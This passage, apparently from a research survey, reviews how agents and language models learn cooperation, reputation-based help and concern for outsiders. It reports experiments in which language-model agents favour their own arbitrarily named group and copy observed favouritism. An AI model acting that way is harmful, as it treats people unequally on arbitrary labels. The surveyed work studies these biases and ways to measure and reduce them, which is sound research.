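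In the simulations, contact widened cooperation only when help was valuable enough. The table shows which behavior came to dominate when helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1.

| Benefit of help in the second stage | Partners from own group only | Partners from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | cooperation within groups | free-riding |
| 7 | cooperation within groups | universal cooperation |

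When benefits were low, opening the boundary destroyed the cooperation groups already had. Even when benefits were high, universal cooperators spread only once there were enough of them, and a simple majority was enough when the boundary was fully open. Gross and colleagues also found that universal cooperation was harder to establish in a population divided into many small groups, and that it broke down if players who contributed but never helped others could still get help.

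These results are compatible with Masuda's condition, even though more contact with outsiders there lowers r and so gives donors less reason to keep a good reputation. Masuda's outsiders see only a group label, whereas participants in the experiment saw what their partner had personally done. Contact can widen cooperation in this way only if individual records are visible across the group boundary.

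People also disagree about how much contact between groups is realistic. Eric Schnell and Michael Muthukrishna argued from another model that indirect reciprocity undermines large-scale cooperation. In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (2024), Gross and three coauthors objected that players in this model get help only from their own group. In *Reply to Gross et al* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna answered that this was deliberate, because local groups are by definition the people we deal with more often. They agreed that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with outsiders more often than with members of their own group. So the two sides mostly agree on the mechanism. For artificial agents, a designer can decide how often groups meet.

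### Learning agents that can see group membership

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) let Q-learning agents discriminate by group. Each donor saw whether the recipient had a good reputation and whether they belonged to the same group. The majority group had 45 agents and the minority had 5, and each agent learned only from its own payoff. Reputations were public, but observers could judge interactions within a group by one rule and interactions between groups by another.

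Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equal payoffs. Cooperation can be frequent even when the outcome is severely unfair. In one kind of stable outcome, majority members help only each other and minority members help no one. With a 90 percent majority, about 81 percent of encounters are cooperative, yet minority members never receive help.

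The table compares the best stable outcome in theory with what the agents learned over 50 runs, with b set to ten times c. Shunning is a strict rule under which any dealing with a recipient who has a bad reputation gives the donor a bad reputation too.

| Rule within groups | Rule between groups | Cooperation: theory → learned | Fairness: theory → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97% → 65% | 1.00 → 0.91 |
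| Stern judging | Shunning | 97% → 72% | 0.98 → 0.73 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 97% → 61% | 1.00 → 0.54 |
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 88% → 60% | 0.87 → 0.54 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97% → 9% | 1.00 → 0.74 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0% → 10% | 1.00 → 0.71 |

Of the 16 pairs of well-known rules, only stern judging both within and between groups led to cooperation in more than half of encounters and fairness above 0.75. Switching to simple standing for encounters between groups looked just as good in theory, but the agents learned to behave much less fairly. The looser rule for outsiders gave agents more ways to keep a good reputation without treating both groups alike.

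Kessinger and colleagues found the largest gap between groups under stern judging, which seems to contradict this result. But stern judging needs agreement about reputations to work well. Everyone in Smit and Santos's model agreed on each agent's reputation, while the groups in Kessinger and colleagues' model held separate opinions.

In the theoretical analysis, minority members also couldn't sustain cooperation, even with each other, if the majority refused to help anyone, but the majority could still cooperate if the minority refused to help anyone.

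Refusing to help a recipient in good standing from the other group harmed an agent's public reputation, so this fairness isn't evidence of concern. To test for transfer, researchers would need to remove that penalty after training and see whether the agents kept helping.

### Group favoritism in language models

Language models can favor a group even when its name is arbitrary. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, from October 2026, reports experiments with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent then made separate one-time decisions, some with the record of those rounds and some without.

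In the costless task, an agent divided ten points between two others and could keep none. In the costly task, it could also keep points for itself. Favoritism was the number of points the agent gave the member minus the number it gave the outsider. The table shows separately how much favoritism the label alone produced and how much the agent's history added.

| Model | Label: costless → costly | History: costless → costly |
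|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 → 1.8 | 0.4 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 → 2.3 | 0.4 → 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 → 2.7 | 1.9 → 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 → −0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 |

In the task where agents could not keep points for themselves, the label alone often produced so much favoritism that history could add little. Once they could keep points, the label mattered much less and history mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, history added about 3.5 to 8 points. The effect extended to strangers who carried the group's label but had never played.

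To find out what the agents had learned from their history, the researcher replaced it with one of four scripted histories. In the first, each group favored itself. In the second, everyone divided points equally. In the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the member of the agent's group who appeared in the test had been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had been generous.

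| Model | Groups favor themselves | Equal division | Own group favors the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

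Every model favored the other group after seeing its own group do so. The agents therefore seem to have copied the behavior they saw rather than become attached to their group. A person's record could override the group's example. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored a generous outsider over a stingy group member, while the four smallest favored the member.

Equal treatment is weak evidence of impartial concern, because an agent may treat others equally only when they do the same. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when playing with copies of itself, but every copy began with an equal division, so each agent saw only equal divisions. After a script in which groups favored themselves, Astra favored its own group too. Its favoritism was 0.2 when the script showed only its own past choices and 5.0 when the script showed only the choices of others.

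Claude Opus 5.5 comes closer to resisting favoritism, since it hardly favored its own group even after seeing everyone else do so. But it copied its group's generosity toward outsiders, so its choices still depended on what it had observed.

Even an equal division wouldn't reveal an agent's welfare weight in these tasks. Recipients got one point for each point an agent gave up, so b equaled c. If points are worth the same to everyone, an agent with a weight of 1 has no reason to prefer one division over another. An agent with a lower weight would keep everything, unless it also cared about fairness or norms. To measure concern, the experimenter would need to multiply the points agents give away, using different multipliers for members and outsiders.

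Another experiment gave agents a reason to depart from equal treatment by making one recipient poorer than the other. Without any history, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the poorer of two strangers one to two points more. Once the agents had a history with their groups, the recipient's wealth generally stopped affecting how much they gave, so this concern for need is a poor basis for impartiality.

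The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, but nine stronger models showed the effect under all four wordings. Wang, Gu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that agents may also treat humans as the outgroup (*When agents see humans as the outgroup*).

### Agents that weaken favoritism among people

Artificial agents can also change how people treat outsiders. In *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, Igwe and Durrheim (2024) placed agents that helped outsiders among a total of 880 human participants. In the first study, the agents were programmed to help outsiders whatever happened. Members of the agents' own group responded by withholding help from them, and ingroup favoritism among the humans grew stronger.

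In the second study, the agents used a machine learning algorithm's predictions to adjust their giving. They kept a good reputation with both groups, and favoritism weakened over time. Participants rated these agents as fairer and more human than the human players.

Igwe and Durrheim conclude that an agent's generosity to outsiders weakens favoritism only if the agent has a good reputation. This fits the earlier evidence that impartial helpers can lose trust. It also means that the agent that does the most good for others may not be the one that always treats everybody equally. An agent with impartial concern could have good reason to favor its own group for a while if doing so later led others to help outsiders, but an agent that only wanted to be popular with both groups might behave the same way.

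### Fair exchange and the people outside it

Wherever reciprocity crossed a group boundary, the people on the other side could give something back. In Masuda's model, groups help each other because a group that refuses to help outsiders with good reputations loses their help. In Smit and Santos's study, minority agents give help as well as receive it. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, members of either group could reward a contribution to the public pool. A selfish agent can treat everyone in such an exchange equally and still have no concern for anyone outside it.

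Suppose a third group, the Greens, can never give. They face the same problem as a single person who can't give, except that a stereotype extends it to the whole group. More contact doesn't help them, because each time one of them has a chance to give, observers see another refusal.

A small change to Gross and colleagues' experiment could distinguish fair exchange from wider concern. The experimenters could add a third pool, multiply each contribution by four and send the money to people outside the experiment. They would also have to hide these contributions from partners, who might otherwise reward them, as players rewarded public gifts to UNICEF.

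A participant who gave everyone a weight of 1 would value a unit at 4 in the outside pool, 3 in the public pool and 2 in their group's pool, so they would choose the outside pool. Someone who cared only about the eight people in the experiment would never choose it, however fairly they treated both groups.

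## Rewarding agents for the welfare of others

In the reputation games, an agent's reward never included other agents' gains. Researchers have tried several ways of adding others' welfare to the reward. Theorists have also studied whether agents who care about others would survive if payoffs alone decided which agents multiplied. The examples again use b = 5 and c = 1 unless otherwise stated.

### Which preferences survive when nobody can see them

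Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, modeled a large population in which people meet in pairs to play a game. Their preferences may be selfish, altruistic or anything else, and nobody can see anyone else's. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. Alger and Weibull found that selection favors people who maximize

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff they would get if the other person did the same as they do.

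The parameter κ is called the degree of morality. Someone with κ = 0 is selfish, while someone with κ = 1 does whatever would work best if everyone did it.

Suppose two such people play a donation game in which both decide at the same time. Giving lowers a player's actual payoff by c, whatever the other does. If the other did the same, giving would bring b − c and refusing would bring nothing. Giving is therefore better than refusing by

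(1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) = κb − c,

so a moral agent gives when κb is larger than c. The introspective reward that Anastassacos and colleagues used has the same form, with a copy of the agent in place of the imagined partner.

The degree of morality that selection favors equals the degree of assortment, the tendency of agents of the same type to meet each other more often than chance. Let σ be the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. A rare giver in a population of refusers gives up 1 every time and receives 5 only from other givers, so it earns 5σ − 1 on average, while the refusers earn almost nothing. A rare refuser in a population of givers earns 5(1 − σ), while the givers earn 4. Givers do better in both cases when σ is above 0.2, or in general when

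σb > c.

An agent with κ = σ gives exactly when givers do better than refusers. With a higher κ, it would also sometimes give when they do worse, and with a lower κ, it would sometimes refuse when they do better.

If people meet at random, σ is zero and the condition never holds. A rare giver then helps refusers almost every time, and nobody treats it better for its preferences because nobody can see them. Selfishness is therefore stable under random matching.

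Assortment can come from family ties or from shared backgrounds. For siblings who each take their values from one parent at random, σ is one half. Alger and Weibull also describe a business school class of 100 in which new teaching changes the ethics of 40 students on average. If graduates choose a classmate as their business partner half the time, σ is about 0.2, the threshold for giving in our example.

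When people can see which group someone belongs to, selection favors a separate degree of morality for each kind of encounter. In Alger and Weibull's model, new values arise within one group, so people with those values never meet each other in encounters between groups. The stable degree of morality toward other groups is therefore zero. Full morality toward everyone would require a population in which people only met others with the same values.

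Selection can favor concern for others without assortment if people can see each other's preferences. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated agents who knew how much weight their partners gave to others' payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, concern for others and cooperation evolved once mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff above 4, compared with 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Agents with moderate concern cooperated with partners who cared about others and defected against selfish ones, so caring brought better treatment.

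This doesn't work in a one-time donation game, where giving lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5 whatever the other does. Whether an agent gives then depends only on how much weight it puts on the other's payoff, so it has no reason to treat selfish and caring partners differently. Even where conditional cooperation does evolve, agents cooperate with those who would cooperate in return.

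### Following a rule and caring about welfare

A moral agent and an agent with a welfare weight behave identically in this donation game if κ equals w. In other games, following a rule and caring about the result can lead to very different behavior.

Alger and Weibull describe a game in which two people each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose Ann visits a country where everyone always chooses A. If she cares equally about both payoffs, she chooses B, and the pair earns 3. Suppose she instead follows the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. She then picks at random, because two people who both pick at random choose differently half the time. With Ann picking at random, the pair earns only 1.5 on average.

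The difference also matters for people who can never repay. Suppose Ann is always the donor and Ben can never give. If both followed the rule "give when you can", Ann would give up 1 and receive nothing, so even with κ = 1 she refuses. She would give if she had been equally likely to end up in Ben's position. Alger and Weibull show this with an example in which chance decides who is rich and who is poor, and a fully moral rich person gives the poor person half the difference in their wealth. An agent with a welfare weight of 1 would help Ben even if it could never have been in his place.

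Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that selection favors moral rules over ordinary altruism. They point out that a moral type can meet Alger and Weibull's definition of stability even when the game has no equilibrium for it to play. Once they closed this gap in the definition, moral agents either behaved like altruists or could be invaded by them. This dispute matters little for impartial concern, because both types donate under the same condition in the donation game, and assortment still limits how far their concern extends.

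### Sharing rewards

A designer doesn't have to wait for selection to produce concern. With reward sharing, each agent trains on a mix of its own reward and the rewards of others. In the version used in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), an agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes on the rest. If there are n agents and each divides what it passes on equally, an agent trains on

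s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards.

Dividing the second factor by the first gives the welfare weight that this reward puts on each other agent:

w = (1 − s) / [(n − 1)s].

With two agents and s = 0.8, w is 0.25. A gift changes the donor's training reward by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2, so the agent learns to give even if nobody finds out. With s = 0.9, the change is −0.4, and the agent learns not to give.

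Agents in larger groups have to share more of their reward, because each agent's contribution is spread over more agents. The table shows the largest share an agent can keep while still gaining from a gift to one other agent, and the share it keeps when it counts everyone equally.

| Number of agents | Most an agent can keep and still give | Share kept when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 50% |
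| 5 | 56% | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% |

With s = 1/n, every agent trains on the same team reward, which weighs all members impartially. A designer who only wants cooperation can stop well before s reaches 1/n.

Designers can also get cooperation with less sharing if they allow unequal weights. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) compares two three-player games. When players had to share equally, they could keep at most three fifths of their rewards in either game. With unequal sharing, they could keep three quarters in Cyclical-3PD, but still only three fifths in the symmetrical game. We get the same two figures for a ring in which each player can help only the next one and b is three times c. With unequal sharing, each player in the ring needs to care only about the player it can help, so the arrangement that requires the least sharing is also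 the most partial.

The reward gives zero weight to anyone outside the exchange. If outsiders appear in training, an agent loses 1 for each gift to them and learns to stop giving. If they don't appear, the reward doesn't determine how the agent would treat them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, add that agents trained on a group reward overfit to the outcomes of the particular agents they play with. Baker shared rewards among agents at random, which avoids a fixed team, but his tests measured reciprocity.

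### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a different reward, based on a theory of why people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players it is

own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead).

In larger groups, the two penalties are averages over the other players. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt.

With these terms, the weight an agent gives to another's welfare depends on who is ahead. The weight is β/(1 − β) when the agent is ahead and −α/(1 + α), which is negative, when it is behind. With α = 5, the negative weight is −0.83, so the agent would give up 1 to make someone who is ahead lose 1.3. In the learning experiments, the penalties recur at every step while the gap lasts, so the exact weights differ, but the signs stay the same.

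Both effects appeared in the experiments. In Clean Up, the game of apples and a polluted river, groups of five agents with guilt found solutions in which two of them regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one area, one envious agent could keep four others from overharvesting by fining them. Each fine lowered the victim's score by 50, so the group lost much of what it had saved.

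Hughes and colleagues also put two agents in separate rooms, with all the apples on the left. The agent on the left could press a button that sent its remaining apples to the other room. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce how many apples they ate. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbor's apples, even though they gained no apples by doing so.

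The gift of apples comes close to the test in which the recipient can never repay, since the rules gave the agent on the right no way to give anything back. But the guilt term included that recipient's apples, so the experiment doesn't show concern extending to agents whose payoffs weren't part of the reward. Guilt also left agents open to exploitation, and Hughes and colleagues found that it produced cooperation only when the whole group had it.

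Guilt is a poor substitute for impartial concern. Suppose two agents have the same payoff, and one can give up 1 so that the other gains 5. An impartial agent would do this, but an agent with guilt and envy would refuse because it would lose 1 and end up 6 behind the other agent.

### Populations with different preferences

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how its reward should compare with the average reward of the others in its group. The target is an angle. At 0° only the agent earns reward, at 45° its reward equals the others' average, and at 90° only the others earn reward. An agent's training reward is its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target.

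The researchers trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. The table shows the average total reward after training in Clean Up and a version of Harvest.

| Population | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents aiming for equal rewards did little better than selfish ones, probably because the angle depends only on the ratio between rewards. A group in which everyone earns 1 meets the target just as well as one in which everyone earns 100, though an impartial agent would care about the difference. The agents at 90° produced much more reward, but a small part of the population received most of it.

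McKee and colleagues conclude that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies, meaning policies that adjust when the make-up of the group changes. Agents in uniform populations often settled into a fixed role, such as always doing the cleaning. However, each agent's changing partners still came from the population in which it had trained. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), describes what makes agents generalize to new partners as under-explored. An agent could also learn to work with new partners without caring about them.

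### Evolving the reward

A designer can let the weights evolve instead of choosing them. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, gave agents a small "reward network" that turned all players' recent or expected rewards into an extra reward for each agent. Agents learned within each game, while evolution slowly changed the networks.

If each agent has its own network and partners meet at random, evolutionary theory predicts that altruism won't evolve, for the same reason that selfishness is stable when σ is zero. Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this:

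- They matched agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so cooperators mostly played with cooperators.
- They gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. The part of each agent that chose actions still evolved according to that agent's own reward.

The shared network resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed reward. Sharing the network works like complete assortment, because a network is only ever paired with copies of itself and so has no advantage if its agents exploit each other.

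Such a network could evolve a weight of 1, but selection is unlikely to favor that weight if b and c never change. At b/c = 5, any weight above 0.2 makes everyone give, and all such weights produce the same group total. Selection would favor higher weights only if training included gifts for which b barely exceeds c. Players outside the group affect neither the network's inputs nor its chance of survival, so nothing in the method favors concern for them.

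*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) bases the weights on kinship. Each agent has a list of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they have in common. One experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents learned to help when the recipient's benefit b, multiplied by h, was larger than the helper's loss c. This is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness.

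At b = 5 and c = 1, an agent should therefore help any agent that shares at least two of its six genes, which covers 56 of the other 63. At b = 1.25, it should help only the six agents that share five. An impartial agent would help all 63 in both cases.

The agents kept a separate table entry for each opponent, so they could not apply what they learned about one to another and could not have extended concern to a newcomer. Rosseau and colleagues plan to use neural networks in a larger world where agents can move, fight and reproduce. Even there, they expect agents to be indifferent to those who share none of their genes while food is plentiful, and they expect some distant relatives to become enemies when food is scarce.

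### Working out an agent's weight from its behavior

A designer who puts a weight on others' welfare in the reward needs to check which weight the agent learned. Behavior alone can be misleading. If Ann keeps handing Ben ingredients, she may want him to do well, or she may just like handing things over.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method for separating these explanations. They assume that an agent i in a group of n maximizes

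own reward + λᵢ/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards.

Here λᵢ is the agent's altruism level. In a group of n agents, the welfare weight w is λᵢ/(n − 1), so the two are equal when n = 2. An impartial agent (w = 1) in a group of four has an altruism level of 3.

The method compares how the same agents behave in different groups. Suppose Ann now works with Carl, who has no use for the ingredients. If she still hands them over, she probably likes doing so, and if she stops, she was probably doing it to help Ben. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each agent in two groups is enough to identify its altruism level exactly, if the groups lead to sufficiently different behavior and the agents play a certain kind of equilibrium. Their practical method also allows for mistakes.

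The table shows the error in the estimated altruism level, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Random three-player games | Kitchen game |
|---|---|---|
| New method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| New method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |

In the kitchen game, the method learned from three chefs who were slightly hostile to each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis then built an AI partner that valued what a chef really wanted, and they could set how altruistic it was. Raising the altruism level made the chef better off, by almost as much as if the partner had been built using the chef's true rewards. With the earlier method, a partner set to be more altruistic sometimes left the chef worse off, because it was wrong about what the chef wanted.

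This shows that altruism can carry over to levels absent from the training data, but the designers supplied the new level and the partner was one of the original chefs. The method also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic toward everyone, which a test of impartial concern would have to check. It would assign a single number to an agent with a weight of 0.9 toward its group and 0.1 toward outsiders. Researchers could extend the method by estimating a separate weight for each kind of recipient.

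Reputation could also distort the method's results. The method accounts for future rewards only through the features of the game that the researchers include. If they left out reputations, an agent that helped others in order to protect its own reputation would look altruistic.

### Training alongside beings that can never repay

None of the training methods above deliberately included someone who could never give. In August 2026, someone with no background in AI safety published rough notes proposing that training should. Nobody has tested the proposal. Its premise is that training agents to cooperate mostly teaches them reciprocity, which fails as soon as the other side can't repay. People may one day be unable to repay an AI far more capable than they are. If an agent never meets weak beings during training, the argument goes, its cooperation will fail when people most need it.

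The proposal is to add such beings to simulated social training, for example a silent turtle that has nothing to offer and a small, fierce dog that is hostile to the agent. The agent should learn not to harm either.

The diagnosis fits much of the evidence from reputation games, but adding a turtle to the donation game doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to help it. As with private acts, an agent trained on its own payoff learns to refuse turtles once it can tell them apart from recipients it gains by helping. Adding turtles to training could even make the agent less likely to help them, since an agent that had never met one might have helped it out of habit.

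The result changes if observers reward help for turtles or if the turtle's welfare enters the agent's reward with a weight w.

| What training includes | Value of a gift to a turtle | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Turtles only | −1 | to refuse |
| Turtles, and observers who reward helping them | −1 + 5 = 4 in public, −1 in private | to help in public |
| Turtles whose welfare counts in the reward | −1 + 5w | to help, even in private, if w is above 0.2 |

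With observers, the agent has the same motive as someone who donates to charity for the sake of their reputation. Only the last row gives it a reason to help when nobody will know. Developers who train language models on moral rewards take a similar approach.

Once the reward counts welfare, including turtles in training could change what agents learn. If every recipient can repay, an agent that helps only those who repay gets as much reward as one that cares about everyone, so training can't distinguish the two. Turtles can't repay, so only the second agent would help them and be rewarded for it. Similarly, moving the coin in a few levels taught the video-game agent to look for the coin. The fierce dog would also be useful if refusing to help it didn't make it less hostile, because an impartial agent would then still help it.

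Training, like the transfer tests, would need to include gifts that take more from the agent than they give the turtle. The designer knows that the turtle gains 5 in a donation game, but has to estimate the gain for a real animal or person, and the agent learns to raise the estimate.

Even then, the agent might learn to care only about turtles. To find out, an experimenter could introduce a kind of being that never appeared in training and offer the agent private chances to help it at different values of b.

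## Teaching language models a concern that carries over to new cases

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model has already been trained on text about turtles and pain, so further training may only need to get it to act on that information. An experimenter can also describe almost any new situation to it in words, which makes transfer tests easier to run.

Several groups have trained language models to take others into account and then tested them in situations that differ from the training. Some tests change only the payoffs of a game. The tests that differ most from the training check whether a model that has learned to give good advice also acts well itself.

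### From one game to others

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Cooperating therefore always lowered a player's own score by 1 and raised the other's by 3, as in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

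The model's main partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. The researchers compared several rewards in this one game. The table shows how much more immediate reward the model got for cooperating than for defecting.

| Training reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Both players' points | +2 | +2 |
| Penalty for defecting after the partner cooperated | +3 | 0 |
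| Own points and the penalty | +2 | −1 |

The second reward, which Tennant and colleagues call utilitarian, amounts to a welfare weight of 1. They call the third deontological because it enforces a rule whatever the consequences.

The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points. Each act of cooperation would have earned it 3 extra points from tit-for-tat in the next round, so it missed a gain from direct reciprocity, as language models often do under ordinary reinforcement learning. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate, although its instructions were still to get the highest possible score. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

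Moral rewards could also undo a selfish habit. Some models trained for 500 episodes with their own points as the reward, then for another 500 with a moral reward. By the end of training, they cooperated less than models trained on the moral reward throughout, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

Tennant and colleagues tested transfer on four games with different payoffs, new labels for the moves and a partner that moved at random. The rule transferred well. Models trained on it hardly ever defected against a cooperator in any of the games, though they usually defected after a defection. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, whatever its partner had done and whatever the payoffs were. It therefore did even better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, but badly in Defective Coordination, where players have to defect to get the highest total payoff.

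An agent with a welfare weight of 1 would have defected there. But during training, cooperating had always added 2 to the total, so a model that chose whatever raised the total and a model that just cooperated received the same reward. As with the coin at the end of the level, training did not favor one goal over the other.

The model may have learned something even simpler, which is to pick the lower-numbered move. Cooperating was "action1" in training and "action3" in the tests, the lower number both times, so a model that always did this would have cooperated in every game. A model trained on the rule could have done well by copying its partner's last move. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the model's behavior changed, and they concluded that it could not reason about the labels in reverse.

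Even a model that fully understood the rule could defect against a partner who is unable to cooperate, because that partner looks like one who always defects.

### From a game to cars and prices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested their models in settings further from the training game. They started with GPT-4o, which cooperated almost every time in three games, regardless of how the payoffs changed. It also cooperated at high rates whether the prompt described it as selfish or moral, so they fine-tuned a selfish version and a moral version.

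Both versions learned from worked solutions to a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. For the selfish version, the solutions maximized the player's own expected payoff. For the moral version, the solutions used Alger and Weibull's formula with κ = 0.5, which puts half the weight on what the player would get if everyone acted the same way.

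Suppose two players get 75 each if both cooperate, but if only one cooperates, the defector gets 80 and the cooperator gets 20. After the first player cooperates, the second can gain 5 by defecting, so the selfish version defects. But if everyone answered cooperation with defection, players would average 50 over the two roles instead of 75, so the moral version gives up the 5 and cooperates.

An earlier version of the paper, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), gives results for two games not used in training. In a trust game, the model fine-tuned on moral preferences invested 99 percent of the time and returned money 88 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning created new concern, because GPT-4o had invested and returned money about as often before fine-tuning.

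In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or an unequal split, and if the other rejects it, both get almost nothing. Accepting an unequal offer always brings more than rejecting it, so a player following either formula should accept. The selfish version accepted 56 percent of the time and the moral version 49 percent, and both always proposed equal splits. The two versions behaved almost alike, and neither consistently followed its formula.

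Outside these games the two versions differed more. Lu and colleagues asked them about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in an accident. Both versions' answers favored saving as many people as possible. The selfish version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell if family members would be at risk, while the moral version's stayed the same whoever was in the car. We would expect that consistency from an agent that counts relatives and strangers equally, although the model's answers had no consequences for it.

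The selfish version's formula contains only the player's own payoff, so it can't account for the family in the model's answer. The model must have filled in the rest from training text about how self-interested people behave, so a human idea of selfishness transferred along with the mathematics.

The moral version also seems to have learned more than its formula. In a simulated market with two firms, when the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price and the moral version charged significantly less. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than the equilibrium price, but the moral version charged less than the selfish one.

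Low prices benefit customers, who were not players in the game. But two identical firms earn the most when both charge the monopoly price, so a firm that considers what would happen if its rival charged the same price should charge more. Perhaps the model had come to associate the training examples with fairness in general. If so, its concern extended to people the formula left out, though not by design, and a different model might have learned to collude.

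### From animals to people

Animals are a useful test of concern because they can never return a language model's help or damage its reputation. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, on a few thousand documents about animal welfare. Midtraining means training on documents after a model's initial training on text but before it learns to follow instructions. In their main comparison, however, they used a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

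Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents, which resembled reports from research institutions. The documents described AI systems that had come to feel empathy for other beings, and organizations that got better results by considering animal welfare, but they contained no instructions to care about animals. For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy of the model they were studying on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers.

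They then asked both models 26 questions about situations not covered in training, including encounters with fictional species. A third model graded each answer on points such as whether it considered the animals' interests and avoided favoring familiar species. Afterward, they trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Later training on ordinary instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
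|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large effect at first, but their advantage over the questions and answers had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The second model's score rose by 11 points during training that never mentioned animals, so the score must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general. We therefore can't conclude from the lost advantage that the model's concern for animals had disappeared too. The comparison also favored the documents, because they contained 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion, while the answers contained 0.19 million.

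A more relevant comparison used a control model trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them showed more compassion toward people than the control did on a separate 15-question test. The difference remained after later training on instructions. Both models in the earlier comparison also got perfect scores on questions about things that only superficially resemble living beings, so they had not learned to express concern for everything.

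Brazilek and Tidmarsh interpret this as evidence that they had strengthened a general idea of compassion. It is the best evidence so far that teaching concern for one kind of being can spread to another. However, there are several reasons for caution:

- The grader was the same model that wrote the documents, and documents by two other models led to scores 8 to 9 points lower. The grader may have preferred answers in its own style.
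- The documents presented concern for animals as something that leads to better results. A model could have learned to recommend it for that reason, and would then drop it where it doesn't pay.
- The questions asked for advice and opinions. The grading rewarded alternatives that spare animals harm at little additional cost, so a high score doesn't tell us how much the model would give up for them.

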